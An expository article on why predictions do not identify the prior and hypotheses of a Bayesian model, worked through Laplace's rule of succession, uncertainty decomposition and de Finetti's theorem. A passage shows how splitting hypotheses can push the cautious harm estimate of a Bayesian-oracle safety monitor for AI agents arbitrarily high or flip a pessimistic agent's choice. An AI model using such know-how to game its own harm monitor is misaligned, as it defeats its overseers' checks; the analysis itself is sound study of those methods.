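# Non-identifiability of the prior and hypotheses behind a predictive distribution

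## Predictors, priors and hypotheses

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster usually starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise and a prior, which weights each hypothesis by its credence before any data come in. The forecaster then calculates predictions from the hypotheses and the prior. Even the predictions for every possible history do not determine which hypotheses and prior produced them, because many different pairs yield exactly the same predictions. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available facts do not determine it. Here that quantity is the whole Bayesian model, both the prior and the hypotheses.

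### From single predictions to a joint law

A predictor is a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every finite history, including the empty history before the first outcome. The definition involves no parameters and does not require the predictions to be good. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, call a predictor a "strategy", following Dubins and Savage. They hold that choosing one is in principle all that a Bayesian forecaster has to do.

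One-step predictions determine the probability of every finite sequence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last outcome.

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The predictor supplies every factor on the right. The joint law is the probability distribution over whole sequences that these step-by-step predictions determine.

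Sequences of a fixed length need nothing further, but infinite sequences need more care. Some claims concern the whole sequence (for example, that a zero never appears, or that the share of ones converges to a limit), and no finite product of conditional probabilities determines how likely they are. A theorem that Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved around 1950 covers these cases. For any predictor that meets a technical condition, which always holds when there are finitely many possible outcomes, exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences has conditional probabilities that agree with the predictor at every step. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives a version of the proof that a computer can check. According to *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025), the theorem is used in Mathlib mainly to construct infinite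 families of independent draws, which correspond to a predictor that ignores the history.

So a forecaster can freely choose the predictions after each history, provided they add up to 1, without causing a contradiction later. Conversely, the joint law determines the prediction after every history that has positive probability, but not after a history with probability zero. For example, if a predictor is certain that the first outcome will be a 1, its predictions after a 0 don't affect the joint law. In the main example below, every history has positive probability, so the full set of predictions and the joint law contain the same information.

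### Laplace's rule of succession

The example is a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a predictor that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century:

P(next is 1 after k ones in n tosses) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Before any toss, the rule gives 1/2. After a single 1 it gives 2/3, and after ten ones in a row 11/12. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts Laplace's own illustration, which became notorious. He put the beginning of history at five thousand years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one may bet 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. His critics mocked this. The rule covers only what can be learned from repetition alone, and they tended to leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who knows what regulates the days and seasons.

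Zabell computes the probability of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 by multiplying the predictions along the way:

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

Now put the same four outcomes in the order 1, 1, 1, 0:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

The product is the same even though the factors differ, because the denominators are always 2, 3, 4, 5. The ones contribute the numerators 1, 2, 3 in turn, wherever they fall in the sequence, and the single zero contributes a 1. In general, any particular sequence of n tosses with k ones has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which does not depend on the order of the tosses. Such a joint law is called exchangeable, meaning that reordering any finite set of outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.

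Many predictors are not exchangeable. Suppose a predictor gives each outcome probability 1/2 on the first toss, then gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last outcome. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 has probability 1/27, but its reordering 1, 1, 1, 0 has probability 2/27. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, warn that the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem does not by itself make a predictor exchangeable, and that the conditions for exchangeability are hard to check in real problems.

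Exchangeable tosses also need not be independent. Under Laplace's rule, a single 1 raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so the tosses depend on each other quite strongly. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that this dependence reflects the information each toss gives about the others, not a physical link between them. A forecaster who treated the tosses as independent would learn nothing about later tosses from earlier ones.

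Some facts about the joint law are hard to spot in the one-step predictions. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the first n tosses are all ones is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. An endless run of ones therefore has probability zero, even though the predicted probability of a one on the next toss approaches 1 during such a run. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how this troubled later writers. If the first n tosses are all ones, the rule gives only an even chance that the next n + 1 will be too, however large n is.

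*Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2013) prints the rule with n + 1 in the denominator. This is a slip, because the probabilities of a 1 and a 0 would then add up to more than 1, and the paper's own joint law for the example gives n + 2.

### Hypotheses and a prior

So far Laplace's rule has been a bare formula. A Bayesian model is a different kind of object, with two parts. The first is a set of hypotheses, each of which is itself a probability distribution over whole sequences. "The coin lands heads with chance 1/3 on every toss, independently" is a hypothesis of the simplest sort. It makes the tosses i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed: every outcome is a separate draw from the same distribution. (Textbooks speak of the likelihood where this account speaks of the family of hypotheses.) The second part is the prior, the weights that the model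 gives to its hypotheses before any data. With hypotheses Q₁, Q₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, the model's joint law is the weighted average, or mixture,

P(s) = w₁Q₁(s) + w₂Q₂(s) + …

for every finite sequence s. Where the hypotheses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

What does such a model predict? By the chain rule, the probability of a 1 after the history s is the probability of "s and then 1" divided by the probability of s. Put the mixture into the numerator, and split each hypothesis's probability for "s and then 1" into Qᵢ(s) times Qᵢ(1 | s). The result is a sum over the hypotheses:

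P(1 | s) = Σᵢ [wᵢQᵢ(s)/P(s)] × Qᵢ(1 | s)

By Bayes' theorem, the bracket is the posterior weight of hypothesis i, its weight after the data s. The model's prediction is therefore a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, and a hypothesis gets more weight the better it has predicted so far.

Suppose there are two coins, one with a 1/3 chance of heads and the other with a 2/3 chance, and each has a prior weight of 1/2. The predicted probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, because the second coin was twice as likely to produce that result. The predicted probability of heads on the second toss is then 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. Laplace's rule also gives 1/2 for the first toss, but gives 2/3 for the second.

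Laplace's own model contains every coin, one for each chance θ between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, so that no value of θ starts with an advantage. A sequence with k ones in n tosses has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ under the coin θ, and the average of this over all θ is the integral

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

with θ running from 0 to 1. This is the number that the chain rule gave above. Dividing the value for "one more 1" by the value for the history returns (k + 1)/(n + 2). The bare formula and the uniform mixture of coins have the same joint law.

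A different prior on the same coins can produce different predictions. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave half of the prior weight to the coin that always lands 1 and spread the other half uniformly, as Laplace had. Wagenmakers and colleagues work out the consequences. After ten ones in a row, the coin that always lands 1 has posterior weight 11/12, and the uniform part, with the remaining 1/12, predicts another 1 with probability 11/12. The weighted average is 143/144, compared with 11/12 under Laplace's prior. Before any tosses, an endless run of ones has probability 1/2 under Haldane's prior and zero under Laplace's. Anyone who sees the predictions can therefore tell the two models apart. The difficulty in identifying a prior from predictions arises with models that do not share their hypotheses.

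### What "identified" means

An early instance is from 1799, when the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier studied an urn instead of a coin. The urn holds a known number of balls, some marked 1 and the others 0, in unknown proportion. Every composition is equally likely beforehand, and balls are drawn without replacement. Prevost and L'Huilier found that the probability of a 1 on the next draw is again (k + 1)/(n + 2). The historian Isaac Todhunter later thought the coincidence with Laplace's result remarkable. Zabell explains that the two set-ups agree in every prediction, so by the chain rule they are the same process until the urn is empty.

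The case of four balls is easy to check by hand. There are five possible compositions, from no ones to four, each with prior weight 1/5. Only the urn with three ones can produce 1, 0, 1, 1, and in that urn the zero is equally likely to come in any of the four positions. The probability is therefore 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, as before. The hypotheses, however, differ from Laplace's. Given the composition, draws from an urn that holds both zeros and ones are dependent, whereas tosses of a coin with a known chance are independent. There are also only five possible urns, but a continuum of possible coins. A forecaster who thinks in urns and one who thinks in coins therefore disagree about what there is to find out, but they would accept the same bets on those four draws because they assign the same probability to every sequence.

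A decomposition of a joint law is a set of hypotheses and a prior over them such that the average of the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, equals that law. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe it as a way for an agent to arrange beliefs, as if chance first picked a hypothesis and then generated the data from it. They note that every process has infinitely many decompositions, many of them not very sensible. A prior, or a set of hypotheses, is identified if the joint law and the stated restrictions on the hypotheses determine it uniquely.

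Under that definition, the whole joint law is known, so the ordinary statistical problem of being unsure of the law from a finite sample does not arise. More data cannot help one choose between two decompositions of the same law, because both give the same probability to every possible data set.

Restricting the hypotheses can identify the prior. Suppose we know that the hypotheses are the two coins from before, with chances 1/3 and 2/3, but we don't know their weights. If w is the weight of the second coin, the first prediction is (1 + w)/3, which we can solve for w. If we don't know the hypotheses, w has no meaning of its own, since a weight is always the weight of some hypothesis. We therefore have to ask about both together, that is, which prior and which hypotheses lie behind a given joint law.

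### Where the question arose

Statisticians came to this problem by deliberately starting from predictions. Bruno de Finetti, who founded this tradition, held that probability attaches to observable events. As Fortini and Petrone present his view, parameters are a tool for getting from past observations to future ones. Berti and colleagues list the practical advantages of specifying a predictor directly, above all that nobody has to choose a prior explicitly, but they concede that finding a good predictor may be as hard as finding a good prior. A statistician who works this way starts with a predictor and derives a prior later, if at all. Fortini and Petrone think uncovering the implicit model and prior is worthwhile for both practical and conceptual reasons, and de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable laws is the classic way to do this.

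Economists met the same problem in the theory of learning, including learning in games, where a player forecasts opponents' actions from their past actions. The player's beliefs about the course of play amount to a joint law. To say what the player is learning, a theorist has to choose a decomposition of that law. In 1999, Matthew Jackson, Ehud Kalai and Rann Smorodinsky asked what makes one decomposition more sensible than another.

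The third group studies trained neural networks. A language model that computes a probability for the next word after any stretch of text is a predictor as defined above. Its texts normally end, but padding each finished text with endless blanks gives the model a joint law over infinite sequences, like any other predictor. (Some language models can run on forever; *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that those built on the transformer, the architecture behind most current systems, stop with probability 1.) Researchers who ask what such a network believes, in the Bayesian sense, about the source of its text are asking for hypotheses and a prior. They cannot find these in the network's design, because its engineers specified an architecture and a training procedure but no Bayesian model.

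## Different Bayesian models with the same predictions

Laplace's coins and the urns of Prevost and L'Huilier give the same predictions only until the urn is empty, but other models match Laplace's rule for any number of tosses. In *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, an early version of their 1999 article, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) consider a coin whose chance of landing 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They write the joint distribution of its tosses as a mixture in four different ways. Since all four mixtures have the same joint distribution, they all predict by Laplace's rule.

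### Four decompositions of Laplace's rule

The smallest decomposition has one hypothesis, the joint law itself, with weight 1. It meets the definition because the weighted average of a single distribution is that distribution.

Laplace's own decomposition, the bias model, has one hypothesis for each bias θ and a uniform prior over them.

The low/high model has two hypotheses, each with weight 1/2. Under "low", chance picks a bias uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and then tosses that coin forever. Under "high", it picks the bias uniformly between 1/2 and 1. The first toss therefore lands 1 with probability 1/4 under low and 3/4 under high. The probability that the first two tosses both land 1 is the average of θ² over the relevant half, which is 1/12 for low and 7/12 for high. Dividing by the first-toss probabilities shows that, after a single 1, low gives another 1 a probability of 1/3 and high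 gives it 7/9. By Bayes' theorem the weights are now 1/4 for low and 3/4 for high, so the model predicts another 1 with probability

3/4 × 7/9 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12 + 1/12 = 2/3

Laplace's rule gives the same prediction. The predictions also match after every other history, because an equal mixture of a uniform distribution on the lower biases and one on the upper biases is a uniform distribution on all of them.

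The last decomposition, the sequence model, has one hypothesis for every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and each hypothesis gives its own sequence probability 1. The prior over these sequences is Laplace's joint law, so the only randomness is in which sequence is drawn, and the tosses reveal it. After k ones in n tosses, only the sequences that begin with the observed results remain possible, and those that continue with a 1 have (k + 1)/(n + 2) of the remaining probability. Al-Najjar and Shmaya remark that the parameters in such a decomposition are just copies of the possible outcomes.

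### How to make more decompositions

We can get from any decomposition to others by a few simple steps. One is to merge hypotheses. If Q₁ and Q₂ have weights w₁ and w₂, a single hypothesis with weight w₁ + w₂ can replace them:

(w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂)/(w₁ + w₂)

Merging hypotheses doesn't change the total predictive probability. Merging all the biases below 1/2 gives the hypothesis "low", and merging all the biases gives the single hypothesis. Observations that are independent given each bias are usually dependent under a merged hypothesis. Under "low", for example, a first 1 raises the probability of another from 1/4 to 1/3.

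Conversely, any hypothesis that leaves some outcome uncertain can be split. Jackson and colleagues split a fair coin into two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. The first toss uses a coin with bias 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/3 under the other, and every later toss uses a fair coin. The first toss is still fair on average, so the joint law is that of a fair coin. Laplace's rule can be split in the same way. Under one hypothesis, the probability of each sequence is Laplace's probability multiplied by 4/3 if the sequence starts with a 1 and by 2/3 if it starts with a 0. Under the other hypothesis, the two factors are swapped. The average of the two hypotheses, with equal weights, is Laplace's joint law.

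A more systematic way to split is to condition on an event. For any event A about the tosses with a probability strictly between 0 and 1,

P(s) = P(A) × P(s | A) + P(not A) × P(s | not A)

This is the law of total probability, and also a decomposition with two hypotheses. If A is the event that the long-run share of ones exceeds 1/2, the hypotheses are high and low. But A could also be the event that the millionth toss lands 1. Each hypothesis is then Laplace's process given the result of that toss. Since the order of the tosses doesn't matter, the first toss lands 1 with probability 2/3 under the hypothesis that the millionth lands 1, and 1/3 under the other. Few people would call either hypothesis a theory of the coin, but the definition allows both. Conditioning on the results of all the tosses gives the sequence model.

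We can also duplicate a hypothesis by replacing it with two identical copies that share its weight, or relabel the hypotheses, for instance by indexing coins by their log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of by θ. Both steps matter below, though they seem trivial.

The predictive distribution P limits how much weight a hypothesis can have. If a hypothesis Q has weight w in a decomposition of P, then wQ(s) can't exceed P(s) for any finite sequence s, because the other hypotheses can only add probability. Conversely, if wQ(s) never exceeds P(s) and w is less than 1, then Q can have weight w, with the remainder (P − wQ)/(1 − w) as a second hypothesis. For example, a fair coin gives a particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 ones about 8 times the probability that Laplace's rule does, so the fair coin's weight is at most about 1/8. With 10,000 tosses and 5,000 ones, the ratio is about 80. The ratio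 grows without limit as the number of tosses increases, so no decomposition of Laplace's rule gives the fair coin any positive weight. Laplace's predictions therefore rule out some models, but infinitely many remain.

### What counts as learning

When the first toss lands 1, the predicted probability of a 1 on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in all four models, but the models differ in where that change happens.

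In the single-hypothesis model, the hypothesis has weight 1 before and after the toss, so the prediction changes only within the hypothesis. In the bias model, each coin's own prediction stays fixed at θ, so the change comes entirely from the weights, which move from a uniform density to the density 2θ. In the low/high model, both change. The weight of high rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the prediction within high rises from 3/4 to 7/9. In the sequence model, the toss eliminates every sequence that starts with a 0 and doubles the weight of the rest.

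So we can't say how far the evidence has moved the forecaster's beliefs about the coin until we choose the hypotheses. In the single-hypothesis model, it hasn't moved them at all, even after a million tosses.

### How much of the uncertainty is ignorance

Researchers in machine learning often divide the uncertainty of a prediction into an epistemic part, due to ignorance, and an aleatoric part, due to chance. The usual measure is entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

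h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the true hypothesis. The epistemic part is the difference between this and the total, and it equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome.

Under Laplace's rule, the first toss has exactly 1 bit of entropy. To divide it we need the hypotheses.

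- In the single-hypothesis model, revealing the hypothesis tells nobody anything. The epistemic part is 0 bits.
- In the low/high model, the toss has probability 1/4 or 3/4 once the hypothesis is known, and h(1/4) = h(3/4) ≈ 0.81. The epistemic part is 0.19 bits.
- In the bias model, the average of h(θ) over all biases is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72. The epistemic part is 0.28 bits.
- In the sequence model, the hypothesis settles the toss, so the epistemic part is the whole bit.

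The split that tilts the first toss to 2/3 or 1/3 has an epistemic part of 0.08 bits, and by varying the tilt we can get any value from 0 to 1 bit without changing the predictions.

Earlier work already recognized that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, concludes that neither notion is absolute. It cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who wrote that the same uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a similar dispute about the error that remains, however much data comes in, when a class of models is too limited to fit the truth. One school calls this error aleatoric because nothing can reduce it within that class. The other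 says it isn't aleatoric because a better class would remove it.

More recent criticism is sharper because people now use the epistemic part to make decisions. In active learning, for example, a system chooses which measurement to take next, and it should avoid measurements that are uncertain only because they are noisy. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) studies this problem for prior-fitted networks, which are neural networks trained on many synthetic datasets to output predictions directly. It proves that if such a network predicts a quantity with a normal distribution of variance s², then for every number a between 0 and s², the prediction is consistent with a hidden signal of variance a plus independent noise of variance s² − a. So even a perfectly trained network's prediction doesn't determine how much of its uncertainty is epistemic.

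Their proof deals with one prediction at a time, and they say that structure linking the signal and the noise across different inputs could make the division between them unique again. The coin example shows that this structure must restrict the hypotheses, because the coin's division remains undetermined even when we know every prediction after every history. Their remedy is to choose the division in advance. They generate synthetic data, so they know the signal and the noise level in each dataset, and they train the network to report both. The network therefore learns the division they built into the data rather than discovering the true one. In their tests, this training usually helped the network choose better measurements, with the clearest gains when tuning the settings of other learning systems.

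In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose defining the reducible part of uncertainty without hypotheses. They object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities, and that the entropy formula above requires random parameters and exact Bayesian updating, which many predictors lack. They instead compare a prediction's current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data. This requires only a measure of uncertainty, a rule for turning data into predictions and a source of data.

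For Laplace's rule, suppose the further tosses come from the rule's own joint law and we predict one extra toss not among them. In the long run, the predicted probability settles at the share of ones, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the joint law. The expected remaining entropy is then 0.72 bits, so 0.28 bits are reducible, just as in the bias model. However, Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reduction by the process that actually generates the data. Nothing is reducible if the actual coin is fair, because the prediction settles at 1/2, while the whole bit is reducible if the coin always lands 1. They therefore treat the mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction, and warn that the estimate can be far off.

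Two papers on language models take a similar approach. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) defines epistemic uncertainty through the limit that a model's own predictions approach as it generates more data. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) treats the latent parameter as fictitious and replaces uncertainty about it with uncertainty about the long future sequence, which an observer could in principle see. This is a good reply for exchangeable data, and it gives a reason to prefer 0.28 to 0.19. The next two sections explain why symmetry and learning both favour the biases. But the appeal to the future sequence isn't enough by itself, because a hypothesis in the sequence model is also a fact about the future sequence, and the epistemic part in that model is 1 bit. The preference for 0.28 depends on the decision to count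 only the limit of the predictions as knowledge.

### Selecting and editing hypotheses

A Bayesian prediction averages over all the hypotheses, but many practical methods instead pick the best hypothesis, drop the unlikely ones or plan for the worst one. These methods can give different results for models that make identical predictions.

The simplest is to predict from the most probable hypothesis alone. After a single 1, the single-hypothesis model still predicts another 1 with probability 2/3. In the low/high model, the most probable hypothesis is high, which gives 7/9. In the bias model, the posterior density 2θ is highest at θ = 1, a coin that always lands 1, so the model predicts another 1 with probability 1. The method fails in the sequence model because every individual sequence has weight zero.

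The figure for the bias model also depends on the labels, because relabelling a continuum of hypotheses can change which one counts as most probable. Indexing the coins by log-odds instead of θ multiplies the density by θ(1 − θ), which makes it 2θ²(1 − θ), and this is highest at θ = 2/3. With log-odds labels, the density after k ones in n tosses is always highest at θ = (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the value Laplace's rule gives.

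Splitting can reverse the answer. Suppose low keeps its prior weight of 1/2, and high is cut into four slices of equal width, each with prior weight 1/8. After a single 1, the slices have posterior weights of 9/64, 11/64, 13/64 and 15/64, and low has 16/64. Low is now the most probable hypothesis, and it predicts another 1 with probability 1/3. The evidence favoured the higher biases, as before, and low is the most probable only because high's weight is now divided among four hypotheses.

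Some proposals for safer AI systems also select hypotheses. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to block dangerous actions even when most of the plausible hypotheses predict no harm. They pick the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and use its prediction as a cautious estimate. They prove that, for i.i.d. data and a true hypothesis with positive prior weight, this estimate is at least as high as the true hypothesis's probability of harm after enough observations. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps the smallest set of hypotheses whose combined posterior weight exceeds a threshold, and plans for the worst case among them.

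The table applies these rules to the coin after a single 1. For the cautious estimate, "harm" means the next toss lands 1. For the pessimistic agent, a 1 is the good outcome and the threshold is 70%.

| Rule for the next toss | One hypothesis | Low and high | Low and four slices of high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all hypotheses | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Most probable hypothesis | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/3 |
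| Cautious estimate of harm | 2/3 | 7/9 | 0.94 |
| Pessimistic estimate of a good outcome | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/3 |

Splitting the single hypothesis into low and high makes the pessimistic agent more optimistic, because high alone passes the threshold and low drops out. With a threshold of 80%, the agent would have kept both, and its estimate would have been 1/3.

These numbers don't refute either proposal. The theorem Bengio and colleagues prove for i.i.d. data excludes low, high and the slices, because none of them makes the tosses i.i.d. It also excludes duplicates, because it requires the hypotheses to be distinct. But the guarantee is about the true hypothesis on a given list, so someone with a predictor and no list doesn't yet have a "true probability of harm" for the estimate to bound. Someone who uses the rule with hypotheses that make the tosses dependent can push the cautious estimate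 as close to 1 as they like by cutting finer slices.

Acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis has the same problem. Thompson sampling, a popular method for choosing actions, draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. If the task is to guess the next toss after a single 1, the method with the single hypothesis always guesses 1 and is right with probability 2/3. In the low/high model, it draws low a quarter of the time and then guesses 0, so its chance of being right falls to 7/12. With sequences as hypotheses, it guesses 1 only two thirds of the time, and the chance is 5/9.

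*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example involving a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. A bandit is called non-stationary when its reward distributions change over time. In the example, the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at every step. The second action's probability of giving a reward of 1 is redrawn independently at each step and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This description makes the bandit non-stationary, but the second action's rewards can also be described as independent tosses of a fair coin, which makes the same bandit stationary.

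The choice of description affects how researchers grade the agent. Dynamic regret, a common score, compares the agent with an oracle that knows the current reward distributions. If each distribution gives a certain reward of 0 or 1, the oracle earns 0.9 per step on average, while a real agent can earn at most 0.8, by always taking the first action. The best possible agent therefore has a regret of 0.1 per step forever, although its regret is zero under the stationary description. Liu and colleagues also argue that some versions of Thompson sampling explore too much because they depend on the hidden sequence. They propose a definition of non-stationarity that doesn't mention reward distributions, so that two bandits that give agents indistinguishable experiences are always classified the same way.

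Editing the prior runs into the same difficulty. Suppose someone wants to remove a predictor's bias towards some hypotheses by giving all hypotheses equal weight. In the low/high model the weights are already equal, and the probability of a 1 on the first toss is 1/2. In the model with low and the four slices, each hypothesis gets weight 1/5, and this probability rises to 1/5 × 1/4 + 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.65, so the same instruction produces two different predictors.

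### Observations outside the sequence

So far the hypotheses have been only about the tosses. Now suppose that whether a lamp in the next room, which nobody has looked at, is on depends on which hypothesis is true.

Suppose that in the low/high model the lamp is on if high is true and off if low is true. The probability that it is on is 1/2 before any tosses and 3/4 after a single 1, and a long series of tosses will nearly always bring it close to 0 or 1. Now suppose instead that we split the single hypothesis into two equally probable copies, with the lamp on under copy A and off under copy B. The copies make identical predictions, so the probability that the lamp is on stays at 1/2 whatever the tosses are. The two models always give the same probabilities for the tosses but can give different probabilities for the lamp. Laplace's rule can't tell us which model is right about the lamp, because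 it gives probabilities only for tosses.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, bases a formal argument on an example with this structure. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measurements can be taken at two places. At the first, where all the training data come from, the results are fair coin tosses whatever the bit's value. At the second, the result equals the bit. Both values of the bit therefore give the training data the same probability, and their predictions differ only at the second place.

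By the entropy formula, all of the uncertainty in a prediction at the second place is epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the answer. But textbooks also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and more training data would remove none of it here. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition. Because a single measurement at the second place would remove all of the uncertainty, Young holds that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of collecting data, and adds a third category for uncertainty that disappears only when the data come from somewhere else.

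One could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked, but replies that many of their systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. The problem also persists in a weaker form when a small fraction of the training data comes from the second place. The uncertainty does eventually disappear, but the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

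Young also tests the popular shortcut of training several networks separately and treating their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In a noisy version of the example, where the result at the second place matches the hidden bit 90% of the time, the correct epistemic part is 0.53 bits (converted from Young's units) at every stage of training. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from about 0.33 bits to about 0.0005. We should expect this from successful training, because every network learns the same averaged prediction, which no longer shows the separate hypotheses that went into it.

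Bengio and colleagues allow harm to be an event that is never recorded in the data and whose probability depends on the hypothesis. Two systems could then make the same predictions for all the recorded data but differ on which actions are harmful, and more data of the same kind would not show which was right.

### Bets on the tosses

All four models give the same expected payoff for any bet on the tosses alone. If a bet pays f(s) when the first n tosses come out as s, its expected payoff is the sum of P(s) × f(s) over all sequences s of length n. The hypotheses and the prior affect this sum only through P, which is the same in all four models. The same holds for bets placed after some of the tosses are known, strategies that change the stakes along the way, and rules about when to stop.

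The four decompositions of Laplace's rule agree on the probability of every sequence of tosses, so no bet on the tosses can separate them. This is stronger than agreeing on a single toss. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents who both give tails a probability of 1/3. One is sure that the coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other thinks that it has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3. They would accept different odds on two tails in a row, because the first agent gives that outcome a probability of 1/9 and the second gives it 1/3.

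Bets on the entire infinite sequence are included too, which explains some of the earlier differences. "The long-run share of ones exceeds 1/2" is a claim about the tosses, and after a single 1 it has probability 3/4 in all four models, even the single-hypothesis model, which has no "high" hypothesis. The posterior weight of "high" is therefore the price of a bet that anyone with Laplace's joint law would accept. No bet on the tosses corresponds in this way to the posterior weight of copy A, because no sequence of results, even an infinite one, would show whether copy A was true.

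## When symmetry makes the mixture unique

If every hypothesis must be a coin with a fixed bias, only one of the four models of Laplace's rule remains. The uniform prior is the only prior over such coins that gives Laplace's predictions. Both facts follow from a theorem about exchangeable sequences that de Finetti proved around 1930.

### De Finetti's theorem

The theorem is about infinite sequences of zeros and ones. If the joint law is exchangeable, there is exactly one prior μ on the biases between 0 and 1 such that, for every sequence with k ones in n tosses,

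P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

The 2019 paper *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem* treats uniqueness as the easy half, and its proof takes only a few lines. A coin with bias θ produces n ones in a row with probability θⁿ. Under the mixture, the probability of n ones in a row is therefore the average of θⁿ over the prior, called the prior's n-th moment. Two priors with the same joint law must agree on all these averages, and so on the average of every polynomial in θ. Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like, so the two priors also agree on the average of every continuous function. For any range of biases, some continuous functions equal 1 on that range and fall to 0 on either side. If the fall is steep enough, the function's average is as close as we like to the weight that the prior gives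 to the range. The two priors therefore give every range the same weight, so they are the same prior.

For Laplace's rule, the probability of n ones in a row is 1/(n + 1). The average of θⁿ under a uniform prior is also 1/(n + 1), so the uniform prior is the only prior on coins that gives Laplace's rule. The proof uses only runs of ones because, with exchangeability, they determine the probabilities of all other sequences. For example, the probability of a 1 followed by a 0 is P(1) − P(1, 1) = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

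Proving that the prior exists takes more work. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, starts from the share of ones in the first N tosses. The k-th moment of this share is the probability that k positions, picked uniformly at random with repeats allowed, all hold a 1. When N is large, the k positions are almost always different, and by exchangeability any k different positions are as likely to all hold a 1 as the first k. The moments therefore converge, so the distribution of the share converges too, and its limit is the prior. Under Laplace's rule, the number of ones in N tosses is equally likely to be any number from 0 to N, so the limit is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

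According to *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023), de Finetti extended the theorem from coin flips to real-valued outcomes in 1937, and Hewitt and Savage extended it to much more abstract outcomes in 1955, although it can fail for outcome spaces that lack a technical property called completeness. In the general version, the prior is a distribution over all possible distributions of a single outcome.

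To apply the theorem to a predictor, we need to know whether its joint law is exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give a test with two conditions on the one-step predictions. The prediction must not depend on the order of the past outcomes, and after any history, "1 then 0" must be as probable as "0 then 1". Laplace's rule satisfies both. The first condition isn't enough. Suppose a predictor gives a 1 probability 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 0. The first condition holds here because a single past toss has only one order, but "1 then 0" has probability 1/6 and "0 then 1" has probability 1/4. The overall probability of a 1 also rises from 1/2 on the first toss to 7/12 on the second. *Exchangeable Processes* shows that predictions that depend only on past frequencies make a process exchangeable if it is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't drift like this over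 time. Researchers have since run exchangeability tests on language models.

### Exchangeability is not enough by itself

If the joint law is exchangeable, the theorem guarantees that some mixture of coins produces it. The mixture is unique only if we also require every hypothesis to be i.i.d., and nothing in the predictions implies that restriction.

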